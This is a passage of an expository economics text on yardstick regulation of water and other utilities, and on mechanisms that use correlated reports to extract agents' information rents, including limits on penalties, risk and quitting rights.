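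Companies know more than the regulator about which adjustments are justified, but they tend to argue in their own interest. Ofwat (2025) points out that Anglian, which had received more than it requested for phosphorus removal, defended the regulator's method as fair when Wessex attacked it. Such disagreements can help the regulator, because a company that gains from a formula has a reason to expose weak arguments against it, but the regulator can't learn from them what phosphorus removal ought to cost.

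The CMA's *Final Determinations* (2026), published in March, gave the five companies £463 million more revenue, or 17% of what they had asked for. More than half of the increase came from a higher allowed return for investors, which has little to do with comparing costs. Base allowances fell by only £32 million, to £14,492 million. This total covers more than the modelled costs in the working paper, so the two reductions aren't strictly comparable, but the tougher benchmark had lost most of its effect by the final decision. By then the CMA had allowed three individual claims, rejected four, and lowered the productivity improvement expected of every company from Ofwat's 1.0% a year to 0.7%.

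None of this measures how much yardstick regulation has saved. Every company in England and Wales is subject to it, so there is no similar company outside the scheme from which to estimate what costs would have been without it. A company's costs may also be low because it put off repairs, and the CMA found little robust evidence about the condition of pipes and treatment works. If the companies that set the benchmark neglected their pipes, their low costs become the target for everyone else. Ofwat's *Cost change draft determinations 2026* (2026) deals with this partly outside the yardstick, by considering companies' proposals for extra spending on the condition of their assets.

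In January 2026 the government announced plans to abolish Ofwat and create a single water regulator for England. Its teams would oversee individual companies, using detailed knowledge of each one, and make decisions about their funding. Such a team might recognise a real local difficulty that a regression misses. But it would also rely more on information from the company itself, a dependence that yardsticks were supposed to reduce.

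### Mergers that remove comparators

Water customers cannot choose their supplier, but a merger between two water companies still leaves the regulator with one fewer company to compare. The law therefore has special rules for these mergers. The official notes, *Duty of CMA to refer mergers of relevant undertakers*, explain that a merger used to require a full investigation whenever one of the companies had an annual turnover of at least £10 million. The CMA can now clear a merger at an earlier stage if the benefits to customers outweigh the harm to comparisons, or if the companies offer a suitable remedy.

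Keeping separate accounts for the two companies would not fully solve the problem. If one owner buys both firms in a two-firm version of Shleifer's scheme, every saving at one firm lowers the price at the other by the same amount, so the owner is in effect reimbursed for its costs. With 16 firms of equal size, an owner of two would still keep 14/15 of what it saved at either, so its incentive to cut costs would be only slightly weaker.

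The effect on the benchmark can be much larger, especially if the merger removes a strong company. If a merger raised the benchmark by 1%, and this applied to all the base allowances of the five companies in the CMA's review, their customers would pay about £145 million more over five years. When Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought SES Water in 2024, Ofwat objected because it expected its cost models to become less precise, with a material effect on some companies' allowances, and because it would lose a high performer that had helped to set service targets for the industry.

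In its review of Pennon's earlier purchase of Bristol Water, the CMA (2022) considered how many independent comparators would remain and whether the lost company was unusually similar to the others or unusually different. Either kind is useful to the regulator, because a similar company makes the average more reliable and a different one helps to estimate the effect of conditions such as a sparse population. The CMA also asked whether Ofwat could change its methods to make up for the loss.

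*Water mergers*, by Oxera, a consultancy that has advised companies in most water mergers since 2002, describes how Ofwat revised its approach to mergers in April 2025. Ofwat reduced its list of criteria from seven to four. It also agreed to consider, as an additional scenario, whether savings from the merger would offset the harm to its cost comparisons. That is reasonable if the savings occur, but Ofwat has to judge how likely they are from another set of figures supplied by the merging companies, which know more than it does.

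The Energy Act 2023 created a similar regime for energy networks in Great Britain, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, has published the criteria it will use. The first case was the Spanish company Iberdrola's purchase of an electricity network in north-west England. Oxera, which advised Iberdrola, observes that a merger can sometimes make the remaining companies easier to compare. This could happen if two unusually small networks became one of ordinary size.

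### Electricity networks and railways

A regulator that doubts its own adjustments can base only part of the payment on peers. Norway's electricity regulator did so for more than a decade with the formula

$$R=0.4\,C+0.6\,C^{*}$$

where R is a network company's allowed revenue, C is its own cost and C* is a benchmark cost that the regulator works out by comparing it with other networks. A company that lowers its own cost by 100 loses 40 in revenue and keeps 60. In the earlier example of flat and hilly regions, a yardstick that ignored the hills cost each hilly firm 200. With a weight of 60% on the yardstick, the loss would be 120. The formula reduces the damage from a bad comparison, but it also reduces the reward for cutting costs, and it does so even when the comparison is good.

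The Japanese transport yardstick caps prices and has no separate bonus or fine. It includes a firm's own cost in the average, which weakens incentives, but it may still work. Harada and Yamauchi cite three studies of Japanese railways, from 1997, 2009 and 2012, that estimated cost functions and found that yardstick competition could induce firms to reduce their costs. A cost function relates a railway's costs to factors such as its traffic and the wages it pays, so researchers can distinguish greater efficiency from the effects of fewer passengers or cheaper labour.

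These studies are more direct evidence about yardsticks than the Medicare figures, because they adjust for other influences on cost. But Harada and Yamauchi report only the direction of the effect, and a small reduction would have different implications from a large one. A cost function also can't rule out every other cause. If all the railways faced new competition from cars at about the time the yardstick took effect, they might have cut costs anyway.

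### Provinces and ministries

Ofwat has companies to compare because the government privatised ten regional water authorities in 1989, and some private companies already supplied water. If the government had sold all the reservoirs to one company and all the sewers to another, a regulator would have had much less to compare. In *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*, Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000) examine this choice between organising by region and by function for whole economies. The Soviet Union grouped its factories under about 60 specialised ministries, such as steel and mining. China, from the late 1950s, relied mainly on provinces and smaller regions that each produced a wide range of goods.

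Their model has two regions, A and B, and two industries, 1 and 2, with one factory for each combination. The output of the factory in industry i and region r is

$$x_{ir}=e_i+e_r+e+\theta_i+\delta_r+\eta$$

The first three terms are the efforts of the managers responsible for the industry, the region and the whole economy. The others are shocks. θ_i affects one industry in both regions, δ_r affects both industries in one region, and η affects both industries in both regions. The government sees only output.

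Suppose industry 1 is farming and locusts damage the crops in both regions. A government that compares regional governors can disregard the locusts, because both governors suffered equally. If it compares ministers instead, the agriculture minister looks bad through no fault of his own. A flood in region A, however, harms both ministries equally but makes the governor of A look worse than the governor of B.

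Regions are therefore the better unit of comparison if the shocks that hit them are more alike than the shocks that hit industries. When the two regions have equally variable shocks, the two industries do too, and regional and industrial shocks are unrelated, the condition is

$$V_R-V_{AB}\le V_I-V_{12}$$

V_R and V_I are the variances of a regional and an industrial shock, V_AB is the covariance between the two regions' shocks, and V_12 is the covariance between the two industries' shocks. Each side equals half the variance of the difference between the two regions' shocks or the two industries' shocks. If regional shocks have a variance of 4, industrial shocks have a variance of 9 and all the shocks are independent, then comparing governors leaves noise with a variance of 8, and comparing ministers leaves noise with a variance of 18.

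To find out which case applied to China, Maskin and colleagues used data on 520 state-owned firms from 1986 to 1991. They estimated how output depended on labour and capital, and treated the remaining differences between provinces and between industries in each year as the shocks. They then calculated how much of the variance in one province's shock remained unexplained once another province's shock was known, and did the same for pairs of industries. In their first comparison, the unexplained variance was about 0.0008 for each province and 0.0030 and 0.0025 for the two industries.

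They made 63 such comparisons using provinces. In 44 of them, both provincial variances were lower than the corresponding industrial ones, and in the other 19 only one was lower. When they used larger regions instead, both regional variances were lower in 25 of 36 comparisons and only one was lower in the other 11. But the comparisons reuse the same few provinces and the same three industries (machinery, chemicals and textiles), so they are far from independent. Six years of data were too few for a formal test.

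Maskin and colleagues also looked for signs that China's leaders rewarded governors for relative performance. They ranked provinces by economic growth and by seats per head on the Communist Party's Central Committee, and compared the rankings before and after the economic reforms. Fujian, Jiangsu, Xinjiang and Zhejiang rose in both rankings, while Anhui, Guangxi and Qinghai fell in both. This fits the idea that growth earned promotion. However, each growth ranking covered a single year, and a province with better political connections might have obtained more investment and more seats.

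The study compares China's real provinces with hypothetical ministries made up of Chinese factories, and it contains no data on Soviet firms. The provinces had spent decades becoming nearly self-sufficient, and they probably resembled one another partly because the government had organised the economy by region. That similarity had a drawback, because a province that makes a little of everything gives up the economies of scale that the Soviet ministries obtained by specialising.

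## Full surplus extraction from correlated reports

Full surplus extraction uses only the contractors' reports, whereas a yardstick uses observed costs. The buyer compares the two reports and never learns whether either was true. Honest contractors' costs sometimes differ, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied. But a low-cost contractor that claims a high cost should expect a mismatch much more often than an honest contractor would, and the buyer can attach a large financial penalty to mismatches.

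In *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, Neeman (2004) credits Roger Myerson with first suggesting that correlated types might let a principal remove rents. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean worked out when this is possible.

### Solving the two-contractor example

Each section is worth 200 to the buyer, each contractor's cost is 60 or 100, and the two costs are equal with probability 0.8. The buyer asks both contractors to report their costs at the same time. A contractor that reports a low cost receives 60. One that reports a high cost receives 100 plus a *side lottery*, which pays a bonus of a if the other contractor also reports a high cost and deducts b if the other reports a low cost.

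An honest high-cost contractor must expect to break even on the lottery, or it won't sign. If it expects the other contractor to be honest too, it puts the chance of another high report at 0.8, so

$$0.8a-0.2b=0$$

A low-cost contractor that reports a high cost receives 40 more than its cost before the lottery. To remove that gain, the lottery must cost it 40 on average. It puts the chance of another high report at only 0.2, so

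$$0.2a-0.8b=-40$$

The first equation gives b = 4a. Substituting this into the second gives 3a = 40, so the bonus a is 13.33 and the penalty b is 53.33.

| Contractor | Paid if the other reports high | Paid if the other reports low | Average payment | Own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost, reports high | 113.33 (probability 0.8) | 46.67 (probability 0.2) | 100 | 100 |
| Low-cost, reports high | 113.33 (probability 0.2) | 46.67 (probability 0.8) | 60 | 60 |
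| Low-cost, reports low | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A low-cost contractor now neither gains nor loses by lying. The buyer can deter lying by raising both stakes by a tenth. An honest high-cost contractor still breaks even, but a low-cost contractor that lies expects to lose 4. A high-cost contractor has no reason to report a low cost, since it would receive 60 for work that costs it 100.

The buyer pays 120 in total when both contractors report low costs, 226.67 when both report high costs, and 106.67 when the reports differ. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, these payments average 160, which equals the average cost of building the two sections. The buyer therefore keeps 120 per section, as much as if it could see the costs, compared with 100 under a flat price.

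When the reports differ, though, the buyer pays 106.67 for work that costs the contractors 160. An honest high-cost contractor therefore loses 53.33 on one job in five. It accepts the contract only because it cares about its average profit, so the scheme satisfies the interim participation constraint but not the ex post one.

### How the stakes grow as the correlation weakens

Now let q be any probability that the costs are equal. An honest high-cost contractor and a low-cost liar face the same lottery, and they differ only in how likely they think a low report from the other contractor is. The honest one puts the chance at 1 − q and the liar at q, a difference of 2q − 1. The swing between bonus and penalty, multiplied by that difference, has to come to 40, so the swing must be 40/(2q − 1). For the lottery to be fair to the honest contractor, the bonus must be a share 1 − q of the swing and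 the penalty a share q:

$$\text{bonus}=\frac{40(1-q)}{2q-1},\qquad \text{penalty}=-\frac{40q}{2q-1}$$

| Probability that costs are equal (q) | Other contractor reports high | Other contractor reports low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −40 |
| 0.9 | +5 | −45 |
| 0.8 | +13.33 | −53.33 |
| 0.6 | +80 | −120 |
| 0.55 | +180 | −220 |
| 0.501 | +9,980 | −10,020 |

If the costs are always equal, honest contractors' reports always match, and the buyer can threaten a penalty of 40 that it never has to collect. At q = 0.55, an honest contractor that spends 100 on its section either receives 280 or pays the buyer 120.

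The formula also works when q is below 0.5, so that a low cost for one contractor makes a high cost for the other more likely. At q = 0.2 the gain and loss swap, so a contractor that reports a high cost loses 53.33 if the other also reports a high cost and gains 13.33 if it doesn't. The buyer only needs each contractor's cost to affect what that contractor expects the other's cost to be, even if the two contractors are not alike.

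When q is 0.5, the costs are independent and the formula divides by zero. The average rent is therefore 20 when q is 0.5 and zero for any other q. Even a weak correlation removes the whole rent, but the stakes change gradually, growing without limit as the correlation approaches zero.

### One lottery for every type

*Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can extract the full surplus in an "ex post Nash" equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no agent would want to change its report even after learning the other agents' types, provided the others reported honestly. If an agent's cost or value doesn't depend on the others' types, as in the contractor example, honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning the agent can do no better than report honestly, whatever the others report.

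The buyer can achieve this with the example's existing numbers. It pays each contractor 113.33 if the other reports a high cost and 46.67 if the other reports a low cost, whatever the contractor itself reports. A high-cost contractor then expects to be paid 100, and a low-cost one expects 60. This is close to Shleifer's rule, but uses the other contractor's report in place of its observed cost. Like a yardstick based on reports, it has the weakness that the contractor is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

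Contractors have a stronger reason to report honestly when their reports determine whether a section is built. Suppose each section is worth only 90, so the buyer wants it built only if it costs 60. The buyer offers 90 to a contractor that reports a low cost and cancels the section otherwise. A low-cost contractor gains 30 by being honest, and a high-cost one would lose 10 by lying, so both strictly prefer to tell the truth. To recover the 30, the buyer makes every contractor accept the same lottery before reporting. The contractor receives 10 if the other reports a high cost and pays 40 if the other reports a low one. A low-cost contractor expects to lose 30 on it, and a high-cost contractor expects to break even.

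With more types, one lottery has to give each type the right average payment, which means solving one equation per type. The unknowns are the amounts the lottery pays, one for each possible set of reports from the other agents. The types' beliefs form the rows of a matrix, with a column for each possible set of reports. The buyer can meet any target averages if the matrix satisfies the *full-rank condition*, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the other rows. In the example the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which satisfy the condition. At q = 0.5 both rows are (0.5, 0.5), and the condition fails. It also fails whenever an agent has more types than there are possible sets of reports from the others.

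### Separate lotteries and convex independence

The buyer can do more if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice when the other agents are honest too (a Bayesian equilibrium). It can then attach a different lottery to each report, as in the first solution above, where a high report came with a lottery and a low report came with none. Crémer and McLean (1988) show exactly when a seller can extract the full surplus by either method. For separate lotteries, their condition is *convex independence*, which means that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs.

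Convex independence is easier to satisfy than full rank, because the weights in an average can't be negative. Suppose a contractor has four possible types and its neighbour can report a low, medium or high cost. The types believe these reports have the following probabilities:

| Type | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
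| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The rows for A and C have the same sum as the rows for B and D. Any single lottery is therefore worth as much to A and C together as to B and D together, so it can't pay A and C their costs of 60 while paying B and D their costs of 100. But the four sets of beliefs are the corners of a parallelogram, so none is a weighted average of the other three, and separate lotteries can extract the full surplus.

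In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo construct cases in which a seller facing a buyer with n possible types earns about (n + 1)/4 times as much from separate lotteries as from a single one. With 19 types, the seller earns about five times as much.

A geometric argument shows why convex independence is enough. Each type t has cost k_t and beliefs π_t, a list of probabilities that we can treat as a point in space. The weighted averages of the other types' beliefs form a shape, and convex independence means that π_t lies outside this shape for every type t.

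Let n be the point of the shape nearest to π_t, and let w = n − π_t be the arrow from one to the other. Build a wall through n at right angles to the arrow. The whole shape must lie on the wall or beyond it, since otherwise it would contain a point closer to π_t than n is. In symbols, every other type s satisfies

$$(\pi_s-\pi_t)\cdot w\;\ge\; w\cdot w\;>\;0$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

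The arrow gives the buyer a lottery. For each possible report r from the other agents, let

$$z_t(r)=\pi_t\cdot w-w(r)$$

Type t expects π_t·w − π_t·w = 0 from this lottery. Any other type s expects π_t·w − π_s·w, which is a loss of at least w·w.

When a contractor reports type t, the buyer now pays it that type's cost, k_t, plus α times the lottery. An honest contractor breaks even whatever α is. A contractor of type s posing as t gains k_t − k_s before the lottery and loses at least α(w·w) on it. Since there are finitely many types, the buyer can choose α large enough that this loss exceeds the largest possible gain. When the buyer does this for every reported type, every contractor does best to report honestly and earns no rent.

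In the two-contractor example, a high-cost contractor assigns probabilities (0.2, 0.8) to a low and a high report. The only other point is the low-cost contractor's beliefs, (0.8, 0.2). The arrow from the first point to the second is (0.6, −0.6), which gives a lottery that pays −0.96 after a low report and +0.24 after a high one. A low-cost contractor expects to lose 0.72 on this lottery. To raise that loss to 40, the buyer multiplies both payments by 55.56, which gives the −53.33 and +13.33 found earlier.

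Convex independence fails when some type t's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Any lottery that is worth zero to t is then worth zero on average to those types, using the same weights, so it can't be a loss for all of them. So a lottery that is worth zero to t and a loss to every other type exists exactly when t's beliefs are not such an average. This is a special case of Farkas's lemma, a result about linear inequalities.

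Lopomo and colleagues note that almost every set of beliefs satisfies this condition if there are at least as many possible reports as types. If someone chose the probabilities at random, there would be zero chance that one type's beliefs were an exact average of other types' beliefs.

The method also applies beyond procurement. Neeman gives the example of two people deciding whether to provide a shared facility. Suppose two neighbours are considering building a drain that costs 800, and each privately values it at either 900 or nothing, with equal probability. If the values are independent, no voluntary scheme that covers its own cost can ensure they build the drain whenever at least one of them wants it, because each has too much reason to deny wanting it and let the other pay.

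Now suppose the neighbours' values match two times in three. An organiser asks both what the drain is worth to them. Each receives 600 if the answers match and pays 1,200 if they don't, a bet on which an honest neighbour breaks even on average. Anyone who claims to value the drain also pays 900 if it is built. A neighbour who falsely denies wanting it has a two-in-three chance of getting it free. That chance is worth 600, but the neighbour expects to lose 600 on the bet. The neighbours build the drain whenever either wants it, and the organiser collects more than enough on average to pay for it.

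### A type whose beliefs lie between two others

Suppose a contractor can have a low cost of 60 for either of two reasons. It may be working on soft ground, which its neighbour shares, so the neighbour has a 0.8 chance of a low cost. Or it may have hired the only good crew in the area, so the neighbour has only a 0.2 chance of a low cost. An ordinary contractor, with neither advantage, has a cost of 100 and puts the neighbour's chance at 0.5. The buyer learns from the neighbour only whether it reports a low or a high cost.

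The ordinary contractor's beliefs are exactly halfway between those of the other two, who would each gain 40 by posing as ordinary if the buyer paid a flat 100. The buyer can deter the contractor on soft ground by adding a lottery that pays 66.67 when the neighbour reports a high cost and charges 66.67 when it reports a low one. The ordinary contractor breaks even on this lottery and the one on soft ground loses 40, but the contractor with the good crew gains 40 and so makes 80 by posing as ordinary. In any lottery that is fair to the ordinary contractor, one low-cost type's expected loss equals the other's expected gain, so their rents always add up to at least 80.

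The buyer can still decide which contractors get the rent. If 45% of contractors have soft ground, 5% have a good crew and 50% are ordinary, a flat price of 100 leaves an average rent of 20. The lottery leaves 80 to one contractor in twenty and nothing to the rest, an average of 4. Comparing reports therefore removes most of the rent here, but it cannot remove all of it.

Full extraction is sometimes possible even when one type's beliefs lie between those of the others. Suppose the costs are 60, 80 and 100, and the three types put the chance of a low-cost neighbour at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The middle type's beliefs and cost are both the average of the other two types'. Paying 113.33 after a high report from the neighbour and 46.67 after a low one therefore gives every type exactly its cost on average. If the middle type's cost were 90, full extraction would be impossible. Any contract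 that paid the middle type 90 on average would pay the other two types expected amounts that also average 90. Their costs average only 80, so at least one of them would gain by choosing that contract.

Albert and colleagues prove the general version for a seller facing a single buyer. In terms of costs, a principal that always wants the work done can extract the full surplus unless some type's cost exceeds a weighted average of other types' costs, with weights that make those types' beliefs average to its own. To guarantee full extraction for any pattern of costs, the principal needs convex independence. This condition may be less common than it looks, because a principal with limited data might merge several reports into one category to estimate their probabilities more accurately. If it keeps only two categories, each type's beliefs reduce to a single probability. Convex independence then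 fails with three or more types, because one type's probability must lie between those of two others or equal one of them.

### A continuum of types

*Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) extends the analysis to agents whose type can be any number in a range, as costs usually can. The condition is again that no type's beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs, but the average may now include infinitely many types. If the condition holds, then for any positive amount, however small, the principal can offer a finite list of contracts that leaves every type a rent no larger than that amount. If it fails, the principal cannot remove some patterns of rent in this way.

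The contracts can be described as entry fees. Before an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each bidder chooses a fee schedule from a list, and the fee depends on what the other bidders then bid. Since a bidder's own bid doesn't change its fee, the fee doesn't distort the bidding. The auction gives the object to the bidder who values it most, and the fees collect nearly all of the bidders' expected gain.

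A modified contractor example shows why the principal may be able to extract nearly all the surplus but not all of it. A contractor's type is a number t between 0 and 1, and its neighbour reports a low, medium or high cost with probabilities (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t². The contractor's own cost is 100 at t = ½ and falls steadily to 60 at either end of the range. No type's beliefs are an average of the others', so the condition holds.

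The buyer can offer the contractor at ½ a price of 100 plus a lottery that pays 400 if the neighbour reports a medium cost and takes away 400 otherwise. That contractor breaks even. A contractor whose type is a distance d from ½ has a cost lower by 80d but expects to lose 1,600d² on the lottery. At d = 0.025, it gains 2 on the price and expects to lose 1 on the lottery. This leaves a rent of 1, the most any contractor can expect from this contract. If the buyer multiplies the lottery's stakes by ten, the largest rent falls to 0.1.

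It never reaches zero, because the loss depends on the square of the distance, so a contractor close enough to ½ always gains more on the price than it loses on the lottery. The buyer could tilt the lottery to punish types just above ½ more heavily, but that would favour types just below. With finitely many types, the nearest type that could misreport is a fixed distance away, so a finite stake is enough to deter it.

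The same limit appears when the object for sale is worth the same to every bidder but each estimates its value differently. According to Krishna's *Auction Theory* (2009), McAfee, McMillan and Reny showed in 1989 how to extract almost all the surplus in such auctions, and gave an example in which no mechanism could leave the bidders with exactly zero surplus.

McAfee and Reny allowed only finite lists of contracts, so it was unclear whether an infinite list would close the gap. Lopomo and colleagues show that it need not. They call a type *detectable* if some lottery is fair to that type and an expected loss for every other type. Geometrically, all averages of the types' beliefs form a shape, and a type is detectable if a flat surface can touch that shape at the type's own belief and nowhere else. A belief can fail this test even if it is not an average of other types' beliefs. The point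 on a running track where a straight meets a bend is an example, because a ruler laid against the track there touches the whole straight.

In their example, two types are at the ends of such a straight segment, and all the others lie on the curve joining them. Any lottery that is fair to the type at one end, and doesn't favour the types on the curve, must also be fair to the type at the other end. If that second type has the lower cost, it can pose as the first and keep the difference in cost.

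The principal can get around this by combining two lotteries. One is fair to the first type and a loss for the second, but types on the curve may expect to profit from it. The other is fair to the types at both ends of the straight segment and a loss for everyone else, so raising its stakes removes those profits, except for very small rents to types very near the first. If the number of possible reports is finite, repeating this step a limited number of times handles every awkward type.

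In the approximate schemes, an agent keeps only a small rent but may still prefer a contract meant for a type close to its own. Lopomo and colleagues leave open whether the condition on beliefs is enough to prevent this. Such misreporting matters little with entry fees, because the auction identifies who values the object most. It could matter more to a principal who wants to learn the agent's type.

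Correlation on its own doesn't ensure even approximate extraction. McAfee and Reny consider an agent of type t that believes another agent's report s, also a number between 0 and 1, has the probability density

$$f(s\mid t)=1+(2s-1)t$$

Higher types expect higher reports, so types and reports are correlated throughout. But the formula is linear in t, so the beliefs of the type at ½, for example, are exactly halfway between those of the types at 0 and 1. The condition therefore fails for every type between the extremes. Extraction does work whenever each type has some report that it considers more likely than any other type does.

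McAfee and Reny also apply their result to bargaining between a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Suppose the seller values it at 40 and the buyer at 70. A third party charges the buyer the seller's reported value, 40, and pays the seller the buyer's reported value, 70. Each side then receives the whole gain from trade, 30, so each wants to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The third party loses 30 on the trade. But if the two values are suitably correlated, it can charge entry fees that recover nearly the whole gain from each side, which leaves it with nearly the whole gain after covering its loss. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and the two sides earn almost nothing from their private information.

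### The puzzle

If these results held in practice, companies would earn almost nothing from their private information. The costs of the 16 water companies that Ofwat regulates are certainly correlated, so on this theory Ofwat could drop its regressions, ask each company what its costs were, and fine those whose answers fitted badly with the rest.

Others besides Crémer and McLean found this. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* lists seven papers from 1985 to 1992 that argued, in various settings, that private information might cost an organisation nothing. McAfee and Reny concluded that information rents, and the inefficient contracts that principals use to reduce them, were an artifact of assuming independent information. They wrote that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm", a remark quoted in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus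 Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006).

The jump at zero correlation makes the difficulty worse. If q is 0.5, the theory predicts an average rent of 20 and a flat price of 100, but if q is 0.501, it predicts no rent and a contract with a penalty of 10,020. Telling these two values of q apart with any confidence would take data on about a million pairs of contractors. A theory whose predictions depend so heavily on something nobody could measure is probably leaving out whatever determines the rent in practice. *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites this fragility as the reason for studying a seller that commits to keeping the bidders' signals independent.

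Heifetz and Neeman list the assumptions behind the theorems: a fixed, finite number of types, risk-neutral agents, no limit on what an agent can lose, and a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities. According to Neeman, Crémer and McLean suggested that their result would not hold if agents were risk-averse or if there were limits on what they could be made to pay, and stressed how much it depended on the common prior.

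## Limits on penalties, risk and commitment

Full extraction assumes that an agent can lose any amount. In the two-contractor example, an honest high-cost contractor loses 53.33 on one job in five, and it would risk losing 220 if the two costs were equal only 55% of the time. A small builder may not have that much money, and a bankrupt one can't pay the buyer even if the contract requires it.

### A cap on losses

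Suppose an honest high-cost contractor can lose at most ℓ on a job. The buyer still pays 100 for a high-cost report, deducts ℓ if the other contractor reports a low cost, and adds a bonus if the other also reports a high cost. An honest high-cost contractor breaks even on average if the bonus is (1 − q)ℓ/q.

A low-cost contractor that reports a high cost gains 40 on the price. It collects the bonus with probability 1 − q and pays the penalty with probability q, so it expects to gain

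$$40+(1-q)\frac{(1-q)\ell}{q}-q\ell \;=\; 40-\frac{\ell\,(2q-1)}{q}$$

The buyer has to leave an honest low-cost contractor this much, or nothing if the figure is negative. These are the resulting rents when the buyer has every section built:

| Largest possible loss (ℓ) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.55 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 36.4 | 33.3 | 25 | 22.2 | 20 |
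| 60 | 40 | 29.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cap, the buyer can't make up for a weaker correlation by raising the penalty. The rent then depends on how much more often a liar pays the penalty than an honest contractor does, and that difference shrinks gradually as q falls towards one half. At q = 0.501 and ℓ = 20 the rent is 39.92, almost the same as with independent costs, so the buyer no longer needs data on a million pairs of contractors to decide which theory applies.

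In *Continuity in auction design*, Robert (1991) kept the correlated types of Crémer and McLean but limited what each bidder could pay. With this limit, the seller could no longer be sure of extracting the full surplus. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* summarises the result as showing that the benefit of correlation vanishes as the correlation goes to zero.

The same holds for groups making a joint decision. In the earlier drain example, the two neighbours each risked 1,200 on a bet when their values matched two times in three. If their values matched only 51% of the time, each would have to risk about 11,700 over a drain worth 900. In *The robustness of the independent private value model in Bayesian mechanism design*, Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998) show that the benefit of correlation depends as much on such large payments as on the correlation itself. If payments are bounded, problems that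 have no efficient solution with independent types still have none when the types are slightly correlated. They take this as support for the usual assumption of independence.

### Ordering less from the high-cost contractor

With a cap, the buyer sometimes does better to leave some sections unbuilt. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, study a regulated firm whose costs depend partly on a public event, such as a change in fuel prices, that is correlated with the firm's hidden type. The regulator uses the event as the buyer uses the neighbour's report. If the event is informative enough, or the firm can bear a large enough loss, the regulator achieves the efficient outcome. Otherwise it orders less than the efficient amount from the high-cost firm, and the size of the cut depends on the event.

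For a single contractor, the buyer behaved as if the high-cost section cost 140. With a neighbour, Gary-Bobo and Spiegel's formula gives a separate figure for each report the neighbour might make:

$$100+40\times\frac{\text{probability of the report if the contractor's cost is low}}{\text{probability of the report if the contractor's cost is high}}$$

At q = 0.8 this is 260 when the neighbour reports a low cost and 110 when it reports a high one. A section worth 200 is therefore not worth building if its contractor reports a high cost and the neighbour reports a low one, as long as cancelling the section still saves rent.

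With ℓ = 20, the buyer cancels the section in 25 out of 32 such cases and still collects the penalty of 20. That is just enough to remove the low-cost contractor's remaining rent of 25. The buyer then gains 112.2 per section on average, compared with 107.5 if it builds every section and 120 if it could see the costs. It pays no rent, but about 16% of high-cost sections, each worth twice its cost, go unbuilt.

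*Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991) compares two kinds of protection for the agent. Under the first, the agent never has to pay the principal. Full extraction generally involves such payments (*Allocating Common-Value Goods*, 2025), but the rule matters only when the correlation is weak. In the example, a high-cost contractor that receives nothing for its work loses 100, so ℓ is 100 and the buyer can still remove the whole rent if q is at least 0.625.

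Under the second, stronger kind of protection, the agent's profit may never be negative. This corresponds to ℓ = 0, where no lottery is possible. Demougin and Garvie find that it always leaves the agent some rent, however informative the signal is. The neighbour's report still helps the buyer decide what to build. At q = 0.8, if the buyer cancels every high-cost section whose neighbour reports a low cost, a low-cost agent that claims a high cost gets the job only one time in five. Its rent falls from 40 to 8, and the buyer's average gain rises from 100 to 106. Demougin and Garvie likewise find that output and welfare increase with the quality of the signal.

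The lottery is harder to design when there are more than two types, because an intermediate type's contract can attract both lower-cost agents, who gain on the price, and higher-cost agents, who gain on the lottery. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) shows that, in this case, a lottery with three levels of profit is more likely to work than one with a single reward and a single penalty. If the cap allows penalties large enough to stop agents from imitating the types closest to their own but not more distant ones, the principal distorts output and still leaves agents no rent.

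### A right to walk away

A contractor that can refuse the job after hearing its neighbour's report is in the same position as one that can't afford a loss. At q = 0.8, the uncapped scheme offers a high-cost contractor only 46.67 when the neighbour reports a low cost, and the work would cost it 100, so it leaves. If contractors can leave without penalty, an ex post participation constraint replaces the interim one. If a contractor forfeits a deposit of 20 by leaving, the buyer can impose a loss of at most 20, so ℓ equals the deposit.

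A veto right differs slightly from an ex post participation constraint, because it also lets a contractor that has lied walk away. Suppose the buyer pays a contractor that reports a low cost 110 if its neighbour also reports a low cost, and 60 otherwise. A high-cost contractor that lied and had to build would expect to receive 70 for work costing 100. If it can walk away, it builds only when it is due 110, so it profits from lying. Compte and Jehiel draw this distinction in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, which studies bargaining over a known sum between parties who each have a private alternative to agreement. If each can veto the outcome and no outsider adds money, some inefficiency is inevitable whatever the correlation.

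Quitting rights are common. Compte and Jehiel point out in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that most labour contracts let employees leave after signing, while employers are often less free to replace them. A buyer of ships or bridges can usually hold a supplier to its contract more firmly, so the theory with uncapped penalties is less unrealistic there than in employment.

### Agents who dislike risk

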